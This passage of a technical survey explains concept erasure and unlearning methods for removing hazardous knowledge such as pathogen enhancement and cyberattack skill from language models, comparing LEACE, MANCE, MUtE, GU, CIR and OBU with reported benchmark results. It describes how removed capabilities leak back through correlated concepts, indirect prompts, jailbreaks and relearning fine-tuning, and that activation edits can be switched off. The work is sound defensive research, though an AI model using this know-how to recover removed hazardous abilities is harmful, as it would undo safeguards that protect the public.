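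A covariance-preserving projection gives weaker results at intermediate layers. It puts keeping the covariance ahead of keeping the activations close to their original values, so it can change them a lot, and every later layer then has to process the distorted input. Editing at the last layer reduces this problem because only the output weights follow it. But by then the network has already recalled and combined the hazardous knowledge, so the edit may change which words come out without removing much of the ability. Erasing an association between an occupation and a pronoun is also much easier than removing the ability to help with pathogen enhancement.

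### Which eraser to use

The partial direction is the natural choice for the narrow target. An orthogonal projection is enough if β is nearly at right angles to the retained directions. If they overlap substantially and the corpus is large enough to estimate them well, an oblique projection that leaves the retained directions unchanged does less damage. A probe will still find hazardous texts from their virology content, so the developer should judge the edit by comparing texts with the same retained concepts.

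LEACE suits the broad target, for example when a developer wants to share activations with researchers without letting linear predictors identify hazardous texts from them. Mean projection is a reasonable substitute when there are too few texts to estimate the covariance matrix. If the developer also wants to protect virology in a frozen model, requiring Pb = b is safer than requiring an unchanged covariance, at least when the labels are as strongly correlated as in the corpus.

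SPLINCE works best at the last layer, when the two labels are moderately correlated and the model's output should continue to follow the retained label. Occupation and gender fit that description better than virology and pathogen enhancement do. Oracle LEACE is useful mainly for research on frozen models, when researchers have labelled every text and want to know how the model behaves if its activations are uncorrelated with the hazardous label.

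All of these erasers act on activations while the model runs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can switch such an edit off, so a developer who plans to release a model needs to edit the weights instead of the activations.

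## What leaks through correlated directions after removal

A developer who has projected out a hazardous direction may still find hazardous information in the activations. It can come from a retained concept that predicts the hazard, an error in the estimated direction, traces that only a non-linear classifier can read, or later layers that rebuild the concept. These causes need different remedies, and the developer can usually distinguish them by training probes on the edited activations. In the table, every probe predicts the hazardous label. Three of the four use only texts with the virology label, so they can't base their predictions on whether a text is about virology.

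| Cause of the leak | Linear probe, all texts | Linear probe, virology texts | Non-linear probe, virology texts | Linear probe, virology texts, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retained concept predicts the hazard | Above chance | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| The estimated direction is wrong | Varies | Above chance | Above chance | Usually above chance |
| Non-linear traces remain | Varies | Chance | Above chance | Varies |
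| A later layer rebuilds the concept | Varies | Chance | Usually above chance | Above chance |

Removing h alone from the noisy corpus of 1,000 texts produced the first pattern, because a linear classifier could still identify hazardous texts by their virology content. A better estimate of h would not prevent the classifier from doing this.

If the estimate of h is wrong, removing it leaves part of h behind, so hazardous and benign texts remain distinguishable even when they match on virology. Noise, wrong labels and unlabelled benign concepts can all cause this error. An unlabelled concept can also predict the hazard, as virology does. The developer doesn't know to hold that concept fixed, so the resulting leak looks like an error in the estimate of h.

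Non-linear traces can survive a perfect linear removal. Suppose that, among virology texts, one entry y of the activation is +1 in half of the hazardous texts, −1 in the other half and 0 in all the harmless ones. The group averages are equal, so a linear eraser does not need to change this entry. But if two neurons in the next layer compute max(0, y) and max(0, −y), their sum is 1 for hazardous texts and 0 for the rest, so a linear probe that failed at the edited layer would succeed one layer later.

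Later layers can rebuild a concept only from information that reaches them. If no classifier, linear or not, could detect the hazard from the edited activations of all the tokens together, no later layer could recover it. So if a later layer rebuilds the concept, the edit must have left a non-linear trace, a correlated concept or some unedited tokens. For example, if a developer edits only the last token of a prompt, later attention layers can copy the information from earlier tokens. Erasing at every layer, as concept scrubbing does, removes linear traces as they appear, but each extra edit can also damage benign concepts.

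Researchers first found such leaks in word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Early methods for removing gender bias subtracted a gender direction from the vectors. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the bias remained in the distances between words. After the edit, "nurse" might no longer be close to explicitly female words, but it was still close to other stereotypically female occupations, such as "receptionist". A classifier could still predict whether a word had leaned male or female before the edit.

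### Recognising a hazard and producing it

All these probes test whether someone can tell from the activations that a text is hazardous. Developers worry instead about the model's ability to produce hazardous content, such as a correct answer to a question about enhancing a pathogen. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, while the content consists of many facts and steps, so a model could retain enough information to identify hazardous text without being able to produce it.

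If a model's activations still reveal whether a request is dangerous after the removal, that can be harmless or even useful, since a model that recognises a dangerous request can refuse it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, criticise earlier work that treated removal as failed whenever a probe could still predict the feature, because a network can contain a feature without using it.

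The reverse error, concluding that the capability is gone because probes can't find it, is more dangerous. A projection at one layer may hide the hazard label from every probe while the facts stay in the weights of later layers. Those weights may respond to h, but they may also respond to combinations of benign concepts that usually occur with it, and these can then bring out the facts without h. To find out whether this happens, a developer has to ask the model for the hazardous content, including through prompts that never name the hazard.

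### When a probe picks up the benign concept

Iterative nullspace projection, the older method that repeatedly projects out a probe's weights, assumes that those weights point along the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that the weights may not, even when separate entries of the activation hold the concept and the benign task, and a probe could reach 100% accuracy from the concept's entries alone.

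The proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest text. Take a clean probe that uses only the concept's entries, and suppose that the task's entries also separate the two classes among the texts nearest its boundary. Tilting the probe slightly towards the task's entries then increases the distance to all of these texts. The other texts start farther away, so a small enough tilt keeps them all beyond the original margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin, so training will not produce the clean one.

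An example with two neurons shows the size of the effect. The first neuron responds only to the hazard and the second only to virology. Enhancement texts sit at (1, 1) and background texts at (−1, −1). More clearly hazardous texts without virology sit at (3, −1), and more clearly harmless virology texts at (−3, 1). A probe that reads only the first neuron classifies every text correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both neurons equally does so with a margin of 1.41, the largest possible.

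Projecting out the direction defined by those equal weights removes half of the squared length of the virology signal and leaves half of the squared length of the hazard signal. It also mixes the two concepts. For text without virology, the virology neuron's value was −1 before the projection, but it is now −2 if the text is hazardous and 0 if it is background text. Kumar and colleagues prove that further projections can't undo this damage, and that enough of them can reduce the activations to zero.

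The test of the theory on real text used classifiers for which the right outcome was known. Each was trained only on texts with the same value of the concept, so it had no reason to use the concept, and a good removal should leave the classifier unchanged. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words. In another, it judged whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept was the author's gender. In the third, it judged whether a tweet has a positive tone, and the concept was the author's race.

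Repeated nullspace projection reduced these classifiers' accuracy to random guessing on the contradiction task whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data used for the removal. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, when accuracy first dropped, changing the concept moved a previously fair classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

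Kumar and colleagues also tried adversarial removal, which trains a network to defeat a probe. On the contradiction task, the probe's accuracy fell only to about the rate at which the two labels agreed. Even perfect removal would produce this result, because the task's own features predict the concept that well. But imperfect removal could too, and here the network still relied on the concept. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend checking accuracy on texts where the labels disagree and comparing it with the accuracy of a classifier known not to use the concept. In the corpus of 1,000 texts, the labels disagree on the 100 texts that have only one of them.

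The proof does not apply to the group-mean direction or the partial direction, because neither comes from a probe's weights. It still matters for testing them, so most of the probes in the first table hold virology fixed.

### How much an ideal eraser could keep

Non-linear erasers might seem to offer a way around the conflict between guarding the hazardous label and keeping virology. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out what any function of the activation could achieve, under these assumptions:

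- The eraser sees the activation but not the label.
- There are finitely many possible activations and labels.
- No activation occurs with two different labels.
- There are more possible activations than labels.

Perfect erasure means that the output o carries no information about the label Z. The paper measures utility as the information that o carries about the original activation x, and proves that a perfect eraser can keep at most H(x|Z), the uncertainty about x that remains once the label is known. The proof splits the information in o into the part about the label, which is zero for a perfect eraser, and the part about x given the label, which can't exceed H(x|Z). An eraser that keeps u bits, where u is greater than H(x|Z), therefore reveals at least u − H(x|Z) bits about the label.

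In the noise-free corpus, the activation has 1.47 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.47 remain once the hazardous label is known. A perfect eraser must therefore lose at least 1 bit, the information in the label. Reaching this bound does not guarantee that the eraser keeps information about virology, because the bound applies to total information about the activation. For example, an eraser can reach it by giving one output to the 900 texts whose labels agree and another to the 100 whose labels disagree. This output keeps 0.47 bits of information about the activation but none about virology.

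The paper does not calculate how much information about one chosen benign concept a perfect eraser could keep, but it is easy to work out for this corpus. Every output must be equally common among the 500 hazardous texts and the 500 others. An output used only for virology texts can cover the 50 ordinary virology texts, but then only 50 of the 450 enhancement texts that contain virology. An output used only for texts without virology can likewise cover 100 texts. The remaining 800 must share an output that carries no information about virology. The best possible eraser therefore keeps 0.2 of the original 1 bit.

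If two labels each apply to half the texts and have a positive correlation ρ, the same argument gives a limit of 1 − ρ bits. The conflict therefore comes from the correlation, not from using linear erasers, and it affects only the broad target.

### The claim that faithful removal is impossible

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, found that linear edits meant to stop models from answering harmful requests often failed against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They also present a theorem that perfect erasure is infeasible in general non-linear settings. According to the theorem, the crudest possible edit, which replaces every activation with the average, changes the activations less, as measured by mean squared change, than any other edit whose output is independent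 of the harmful label.

The theorem as stated in the May 2025 version is false. A counterexample is a corpus where hazard and virology are independent and each applies to half the texts, with h = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). Replacing the first neuron with its average and leaving the second alone makes the output depend only on virology, so it is independent of the hazard. The mean squared change is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for replacing the whole activation with its average.

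The error is in one step of the proof, which treats an output that is independent of the label as constant once the label is known. Independence only requires the output to have the same distribution for every label, so the output can still vary from text to text, as the virology neuron does here. The theorem's assumptions don't exclude this example, since they require only that the activation have finite variance and carry some information about the label. They also allow linear erasure, which Yang and colleagues themselves describe as feasible.

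Plots of the activations showed a curved boundary between jailbreak prompts and benign ones, so a linear edit could easily leave traces of the hazardous concept behind. That is a reason to try non-linear erasers, though how much they damage the benign concept depends on how closely it is correlated with the hazardous one.

### Erasers for non-linear traces

Non-linear traces are often large. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, erased three concepts from the middle layers of 13 language models: sycophancy, the gender of the person in a short biography, and whether an answer is safe. After LEACE, a small neural network still predicted the erased concept, on average, 18.6 percentage points better than always guessing the more common label. Sycophancy was an exception, because linear erasure was already enough. Adding a projection that removes the largest differences in spread between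 the two groups reduced the average to 8.9 points. About half of the trace was therefore a difference in spread, like the entry that was ±1 in hazardous texts and 0 in the others.

MANCE is based on the hypothesis that natural activations lie close to a thin, curved surface, and that edits along this surface do less damage to other concepts, including unlabelled ones. It trains a non-linear probe and finds the direction that most changes the probe's prediction for each activation. It then finds the nearest natural activations, computes the main directions in which they vary, and keeps only the part of the edit that lies along those directions. The distance to these neighbours limits the size of each step. MANCE repeats this process many times, retraining the probe every eight rounds.

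The full version, which starts with LEACE and the correction for spread, reduced the average leakage to 0.0 points. It did this in 37 of the 39 combinations of model and concept while lowering accuracy on a chosen benign concept by at most 3 points. A version that took steps of similar size in any direction left 9.8 points and stayed within the 3-point limit in only 30 combinations, so following the surface evidently helped.

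In the biographies, gender is strongly correlated with profession, so it was still hard to erase gender without losing accuracy on profession. When Avitan and colleagues allowed profession accuracy to fall by at most 1 point, MANCE hid gender completely in 3 of the 13 models. When they allowed 5 points, it did so in 12. The leakage figures come from one type of probe, and Avitan and colleagues present them as measurements, not guarantees.

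Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, tries to approach the theoretical limit directly. The method gives each class its own invertible transformation, alternating between rotating the activations and rescaling each entry within each class to follow a bell curve. Once every class has the same distribution, the output no longer reveals the class. Because each transformation is invertible, someone who knew the class could recover the original activation exactly.

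To work perfectly, MUtE needs a classifier that always identifies the concept from the activation, because the eraser uses the result to choose a transformation. Real classifiers make mistakes, and Saillenfest shows that misclassified examples get the wrong transformation and end up in the wrong places. MUtE still reduced probe accuracy to the level of guessing the most common class on several text datasets. On the biographies, accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 70.2%, while two earlier non-linear methods reduced it to 55.4% and 51.2%, but on a set of tweets MUtE preserved the benign task slightly less well than those methods. In word embeddings, the similarity between words matched human judgements as well as before, but each word kept only 19% of its closest neighbours.

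Even when the activation can be recovered with the label, the benign concept may not be readable without it. In the corpus of 1,000 texts, 90% of the activations within each class are identical to one another. Matching the two classes' distributions exactly would therefore map the common hazardous text, which contains virology, to the same point as the common harmless text, which doesn't.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) used a simulation to measure how much benign content is lost when it is related to the erased concept. Their eraser trains one network to compress the activation into a code that is independent of the concept, and another to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept label. If the rebuilding is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, the code keeps as much information as any perfect eraser can.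 It can keep all the benign content only if that content is also independent of the concept. In the simulation, three numbers represented the benign content. Two were unrelated to the concept, and the researchers varied how strongly the third was related to it. A probe for the concept stayed at chance throughout. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the third became harder to recover as its relationship to the concept grew stronger.

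On the biographies, with gender prediction close to chance, the eraser kept profession accuracy at about 74%, compared with 61% for the best version of an earlier method. Non-linear erasure therefore looks practical for hiding a label. None of these three studies tested whether erasing a label removes a body of technical knowledge.

### When a model produces what it should have lost

Image generators give clearer evidence about whether a model can still produce a removed concept, because anyone can see whether it appears in the image. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tested 13 unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They removed concepts such as "horse" and then used prompts that implied the concept without naming it, such as one about a jockey at a racetrack. They also asked for neighbouring concepts, such as donkeys.

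The table shows averages over five removed concepts: dog, bear, horse, cat and castle.

| Method | Direct prompts that no longer give the concept | Indirect prompts that still give it | Neighbouring concepts preserved (unedited model = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0% | 58.7% | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1 |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8 |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0 |

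No method suppressed more than 90% of direct prompts while preserving more than 80% of the neighbours. TRUST, which updates only neurons associated with the target, came closest, with 94.2% suppression and 76.4% preservation. The indirect images are serious leaks because the model used the context to produce the removed content, not merely to recognise it. For pathogen enhancement, the equivalent would be a series of ordinary-looking virology questions whose answers together supply the dangerous information.

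Wang and colleagues explain the trade-off with a lower bound on the damage. Let κ be the share of the target concept's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy. Let ε be the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target, and let L limit how quickly that probability can change as the activation moves. The average shift γ in the activations of other concepts then satisfies

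γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

The argument is that removal must lower the probability of producing the target from about 1 to ε, so the target's activations must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the target's activation region, so their activations move too.

This last step needs care because κ is a share of the target's region, not of the prompts for other concepts. Suppose pathogen enhancement lies entirely inside the much larger virology region. Then κ is 1, but few ordinary virology prompts may fall in the shared part, so the average damage could be small. The full proof therefore needs an additional regularity assumption. Moving an activation also doesn't always harm a benign ability, since the change may not affect later layers.

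The experiments support a link between overlap and damage. STEREO preserved 32% of the neighbours of "castle", where the estimated overlap κ was 0.27, but only 2% of the neighbours of "dog", where κ was 0.89. The trend was much weaker among five other concepts, where average preservation across four methods fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. Wang and colleagues did not test harmful content.

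Strong connections to other knowledge can make a fact either harder or easier to remove from a language model. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with facts about Harry Potter and US senators in four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They built a network of people, places and events that occur together in the source texts. The main entanglement score in their framework, SKEB, adds up the entities a prompt mentions, giving more weight to those close to the network's central figures.

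Before unlearning, the models recalled facts more often when prompts had high scores, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, WHP, retrains the model to give generic continuations in place of the facts. It weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33, so well-connected facts were still more likely to leak. The other method, GA+KL, directly lowers the probability of the facts while holding other outputs steady. It made the correlation negative, at −0.14 to −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts being unlearned, so the training damages those parameters repeatedly.

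To test for cause and effect, they rewrote prompts to name more or fewer entities without changing the question. Raising the score increased recall from 11% to 69% after WHP but lowered it from 13% to 4% after GA+KL. Lowering the score had the opposite effects. These results suggest that the score affects recall, but naming an extra person or bill may also give the model a hint. Recall before the rewrites also fits the theory poorly. After GA+KL, it was 37% for prompts that began with high scores and 13% for those that began with low scores, although the negative correlation would suggest the reverse.

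Shah and colleagues also trained models to predict from a prompt's structure whether the language model would recall the fact. The best, a random forest, reached an AUC of 0.834 on prompts not used in training, which means it would rank a random recalled fact above a random unrecalled one about 83% of the time. A simpler logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.799. Both predictors were also given the language model's size and which unlearning method, if any, had been applied to it. Since the data included models before unlearning, part of the predictors' success came from separating those models from the unlearned ones. The predictions carried over only partially from one subject to the other. A developer could use such scores to decide which hazardous questions to test first, but a low score would not justify leaving a question out.

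## Carrying the method into a language model's weights

A developer can make an activation edit permanent by multiplying it into the weights. If the next layer computes Wx, replacing W with WP gives the same output as applying the eraser P first, and leaves no separate step for anyone to switch off. But this removes h only from the input to that one matrix. A transformer's layers add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, so h stays in the stream and later matrices can still use it. The developer could multiply P into every matrix that takes the stream as input. Even then, the benign directions that usually occur with h could still lead the model to produce the hazardous facts.

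Unlearning methods train the weights on hazardous text. They compute the gradient of a forget loss, which measures how the loss changes with each weight, and move the weights in the opposite direction. For texts about pathogen enhancement, much of that gradient involves weights the model also uses for virology. Partialling out here means removing from the forgetting update whatever it shares with the gradient on retained text.

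### How forgetting one text changes another

For a single token, let a be the activation entering a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the forget loss with respect to the matrix's output. A training step of size η changes the matrix by

ΔW = −η g aᵀ

where g aᵀ is the matrix of all products of an entry of g with an entry of a. For another text, with activation a′ and loss gradient g′, the matrix's output changes by −η (a·a′) g. For small steps, that text's loss changes by

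−η (a·a′)(g·g′)

The spillover is thus the overlap between the two activations times the overlap between the two gradients.

In the two-neuron example with b = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8), the enhancement text is at a = (1.6, 0.8), so a·a = 3.2. Its overlap with the virology text at (1, 0) is 1.6, so a forgetting step changes the matrix's output for virology half as much as for the enhancement text. If the developer first subtracts from a its component along b, the update uses (0, 0.8). The change for virology is then zero, but the change for the enhancement text falls from 3.2 to 0.64, so the step has to be five times as large to have the same effect on the enhancement text.

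Real spillover can be larger than this. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) compared the weight updates for pairs of facts in the small model Llama-3.2-1B. The update that unlearns "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". They describe this as unlearning the Madrid fact 84% as strongly. More distant facts, such as the composition of salt, scored around 10%. The Paris fact itself scored only 54% in German, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. Unlearning a fact can therefore damage a different fact in the same wording more than it damages the target fact in another language.

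### Where the comparison with regression holds

Put the gradients of some retained texts in the columns of a matrix U, and let g_f be the forget gradient. Projecting g_f off the retained gradients leaves

g_f − U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀg_f

This is the residual from a least-squares regression of g_f on the retained gradients. Each weight is an observation and each retained text supplies a control variable, whereas in the regressions on labels each text was an observation and each label was a variable. The residual is orthogonal to each of the controls, just as Z̃ was uncorrelated with the virology label.

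The problems with omitted variables and collinearity also occur here. A benign ability that no retained text uses is an omitted variable, so nothing prevents the update from damaging it. If the retained texts are too similar to the hazardous ones, protecting them removes most of the forget gradient and leaves little to unlearn with, as happened with collinear labels.

But the comparison fails in three respects. In the label regression, more texts improved the estimate of a fixed set of coefficients, whereas here each retained text adds another control. With few texts, most benign abilities are unprotected, but with enough texts, the texts' gradients would span every direction and the weights could not change.

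The protection is also only first-order, because the retain gradients change as the weights move. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a step of length s that has no overlap with the retain gradient can raise the retain loss by at most ½Ks², where K limits how fast that gradient changes. Covering the same distance in twice as many steps halves the maximum total increase, if the developer recomputes the gradients at every step.

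A joint regression estimates h itself, while this kind of projection keeps only the part of h at right angles to the retained directions, which is (0, 0.8) in the example. Projecting that vector out of the activations left 60% of the hazard signal. A weight edit can remove more of the signal without affecting virology. With q = (0, 1.25), the change ΔW = −W h qᵀ has no effect on b, because q·b = 0, and cancels the whole response to h, because q·h = 1. Protecting b limits which inputs can trigger the change, but it doesn't limit how the change affects the output.

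### Projecting forget gradients off retain gradients

Zhou and colleagues' method, which they call GU, can be added to most gradient-based unlearning methods. At each training step it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the combined forget and retain loss.
2. On a small batch of retained text, compute the gradient of a second loss that measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's.
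3. Add this retain gradient to a small stored set of directions U, after removing what the set already covers.
4. Recover the forget gradient g_f from the combined gradient, and remove its components along U.
5. Add back the retain gradient g_r and take the step.

In symbols, the weights θ change to

θ − ρ(P⊥g_f + g_r), where P⊥ = I − U(UᵀHU)⁻¹UᵀH

Here ρ is the step size. The projection needs the matrix H because most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each entry of the gradient by √v, where v is a running average of that entry's square. This rescaling can undo an ordinary projection. For example, if two weights have √v = (1, 2), a forget gradient of (1, 0) and a retain gradient of (1, 1), an ordinary projection gives (0.5, −0.5), which is orthogonal to the retain gradient. Adam rescales this to (0.5, −0.25), which is no longer orthogonal to it. If H weights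 the entries by 1/√v, the projection gives (0.33, −0.67), which Adam rescales to (0.33, −0.33), so the final step leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order.

The published algorithm does not quite achieve this. It weights the entries by 1/v, although an ablation in the same paper gives the weight as 1/√v. With 1/v, the final step in the example is (0.2, −0.4), which overlaps with (1, 1) again.

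The algorithm also restores some of what it removed, up to half the length of the part it kept. It restores directions in which the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs. This raises the retain loss, although the stated reason for doing it is to lower that loss. For example, if the forget gradient is 1 and the retain gradient is −1 along some direction, a step against the forget gradient raises the retain loss. If the code follows the printed rule, the guarantee does not hold for the method as run.

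The method nevertheless did well on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers first train a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget a few. Zhou and colleagues added GU to SimNPO, which penalises a model for giving the answers it should forget, and measured extraction strength, or how readily the model reproduces the original text. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had to forget 1% of the authors, adding GU lowered extraction strength on those authors from 0.310 to 0.118 and left it at 0.83 on the others. When a 3-billion-parameter model had to forget 5%, adding GU raised extraction strength on the retained authors from 0.61 to 0.80.

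On MUSE, which tests forgetting of particular books and news articles, GU cut extraction strength on the news articles by 46%. For the books, it raised the quality of answers to retained questions by 17%.

The gains almost disappeared on hazardous knowledge. The paper's headline figure for WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, is a drop of 0.36%, which is a relative change from 41.92% to 41.77%, or three questions out of 1,987. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, which scored 44.5% on WMDP-Cyber and 58.5% on MMLU before unlearning.

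| Unlearning method | WMDP-Cyber without GU | WMDP-Cyber with GU | MMLU without GU | MMLU with GU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 24.2% | 23.8% | 47.7% | 49.4% |
| WGA | 24.6% | 38.2% | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| NPO | 34.6% | 36.7% | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| UNDIAL | 38.3% | 37.9% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| SimNPO | 41.9% | 41.8% | 56.6% | 56.6% |

WGA alone reduced both the cybersecurity and MMLU scores to chance, so it had broken the model rather than removing only the cybersecurity knowledge. Adding GU restored most of the general ability but also most of the hazardous knowledge. The best result in the table, gradient difference with GU, still lowered MMLU by 9 points.

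The results probably differ from those on TOFU because of how the model learned the knowledge. It learned about TOFU's invented authors in one round of training, and they are largely unrelated to one another. It learned about cyberattacks alongside ordinary programming, so less of the gradient for that knowledge lies outside the retained directions. Even on TOFU, forgetting got worse in 21 of 72 combinations of model, method and number of authors, while retention improved in 66.

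GU's low overhead has a similar drawback. GU added at most 3% to the running time, and in a 1-billion-parameter model, storing one direction for each block of weights lowered extraction strength as much as storing 32. But so few directions can protect only the average over retained texts. If two benign texts have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), an update along (1, −1) leaves their average loss unchanged while one improves and the other gets worse. A drop in virology performance could go unnoticed in such an average, as it did in the overall MMLU score.

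### Removing what hazardous texts have in common

Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, needs no retained text to choose its controls. It treats any direction that is frequent in the activations as too general to unlearn. The directions come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The steps are:

1. Run the forget texts through the model, and record the activation entering each feed-forward module and the gradient coming back to its output.
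2. Compute the average activation and the leading principal components p₁, p₂ and so on. Do the same for the gradients.
3. Remove these from every activation and gradient, and build the weight update from what is left.
4. Recompute the components after each pass through the forget texts.

If u is the average activation scaled to length one, the purified activation is

a_pure = a′ − Σᵢ (a′·pᵢ) pᵢ, where a′ = a − (a·u) u

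and the update is ΔW = −η g_pure a_pureᵀ, summed over tokens. Both factors in the spillover formula shrink, so a text that shares only common activations or only common gradients with the forget set has little to lose. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and found that any number from 12 to 48 worked about as well.

The components worked best when they came from the forget texts themselves. In the model x = m + R b + Z h + e, every forget text has Z = 1 and nearly every one has R = 1, so both b and h end up in the average activation, and CIR removes them from the update. The rest of the update comes mostly from e, which includes whatever distinguishes one hazardous fact from another. CIR therefore removes facts one at a time, without targeting h, the general direction that marks a text as being about enhancement.

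Picking out harmful representations by their frequency suits knowledge better than dispositions. Sondej and Yang note that the harmful representations behind a tendency such as deceptiveness are common, so a developer could not pick them out this way.

They tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B, using WMDP questions that the model could answer. For each question, they wrote three short sentences stating the fact and almost nothing else. The forget loss pushed the output of the feed-forward modules away from its original direction. They stopped training when the model's loss on encyclopaedia text had risen by 0.1%. They then attacked the unlearned model by fine-tuning it for 100 epochs on 80% of the facts, and tested it on the other 20%. The fine-tuning data doesn't include the tested facts, so any recovery must come from knowledge that the unlearning left in place.

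After the attack, CIR had lowered accuracy on the biology questions 80 times as much as the best earlier method, and on the cybersecurity questions 30 times as much. These ratios are large mainly because the earlier methods had little lasting effect. Accuracy can fall by at most 75 points, from perfect to chance, so an 80-fold ratio means that the best earlier method lowered it by less than one point. The claim that CIR does 30 times less damage reflects the stopping rules, which allowed the other methods to raise the loss by 3%.

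A smaller experiment, with no retain training and an allowed 0.5% rise in loss, measured the projection's contribution more directly. After the attack, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 57.2% with the loss from an earlier method, Circuit Breakers, applied to layers 6 to 12. Adding CIR's projection lowered accuracy to 43.7%, and then switching to Sondej and Yang's own loss lowered it to 37.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the projection, which removes the common components.

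The 0.1% limit came from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attack. Fine-tuning could undo the forgetting that happened after the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, but not the forgetting before that point. Sondej and Yang suggest that later forgetting works by damaging general biology knowledge, which the attacker can restore because the fine-tuning texts also contain it. If so, collateral damage is a warning sign that the forgetting will not last. They found the limit by trial and error on one model, so it may differ for other models and attacks.

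CIR's tests covered 112 facts in biology and 165 in cybersecurity, all stated in the forget set. CIR takes under three seconds of computing per fact, so the obstacle to covering more is that somebody has to write them down. Existing forget sets contain mostly benign text, and publishing a thorough list of hazardous facts would itself be dangerous.

### Protecting the space that benign neighbours use

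Ronchetti's method, Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU), takes its controls from benign queries matched to hazardous ones. It collects the activations a that enter a layer when the model reads the benign queries, and averages the products a aᵀ over all tokens:

K = average of a aᵀ

The leading eigenvectors of K are the directions in which these activations are largest. OBU keeps enough of them, as the columns of V, to account for 95% of the activations' total squared length. It then multiplies every weight change by P⊥ = I − VVᵀ, so that

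(ΔW P⊥) a = 0 for any activation a in the protected space

This guarantee is stronger than GU's in one respect. A matrix acts linearly on its input, so the output stays exactly the same no matter how large the weight change is.

Ronchetti applied the projection in two ways. Projected LoRA trains a small add-on matrix to make hazardous text less likely, with P⊥ applied to its input, and then merges it into W. Closed-form surgery needs no training. It finds the leading directions of the hazardous activations, forms the projection P_f onto them, and sets

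W′ = W − W P_f P⊥

Both edits changed only the attention layers' output matrices in the last quarter of the network.

In those matrices, the protected space took up 8.0% of the input dimensions on average when Ronchetti measured it with 100 benign queries, but the space grows with the number of queries. In the residual stream, it took up 4.0% of the dimensions with 10 queries, 16.0% with 100 and 26.6% with 500. The edits used 2,076 queries, so they probably protected more than 8% of the input dimensions, which would leave less room to change the weights.

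Directions that account for 95% of the squared length may hold much less than 95% of the model's knowledge. In a middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, five directions accounted for 90% of the squared length over 500 queries. These directions may carry little more than features common to all text, while the unprotected remainder holds much of the specialised content. Raising the threshold to 99% would protect 59% of the residual stream on average.

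The table shows the results for Projected LoRA at the 95% threshold. Compliance is the share of hazardous requests that the model answered instead of refusing.

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | WMDP-Cyber before | WMDP-Cyber after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% | 3.9% | 49.3% | 48.0% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% | 23.3% | 41.1% | 40.6% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
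| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% | 66.9% | 38.4% | 28.1% | 52.4% | 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% | 99.6% | 42.7% | 42.1% | 58.0% | 58.2% |

Qwen became much less willing to answer, but it still picked the right answer to hazardous questions almost as often as before. The same training had no effect on SmolLM3, which almost never refused anything to begin with. Ronchetti interprets this to mean that making hazardous text less likely pushes a model towards refusals it has already learned to give. The only large fall in hazardous knowledge was on Granite, which also lost 20 points of general knowledge.

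The measure of benign ability has the same limitation. After Projected LoRA, the four models still complied with at least 99.8% of matched benign queries, but nobody checked whether the answers were right. A LoRA edit of Qwen without the projection also left benign compliance unchanged. When attackers used benign example dialogues to elicit hazardous answers, they succeeded 1.3% of the time overall against this edit and 10.0% against OBU. Ronchetti attributes the lower rate to damage to the model's handling of the benign examples. That may be right, but the compliance measure did not detect any such damage, so the experiment has not yet shown that the projection preserves anything.

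The relearning test is equally inconclusive. Over 100 steps of fine-tuning on new hazardous text, Qwen's WMDP-Cyber score did not recover after either version of OBU, whereas after ordinary LoRA it regained half its loss within 30 steps. But Projected LoRA had lowered the score by only 1.2 points, about the size of the random error on a test of 1,987 questions, so the model had almost nothing to relearn.

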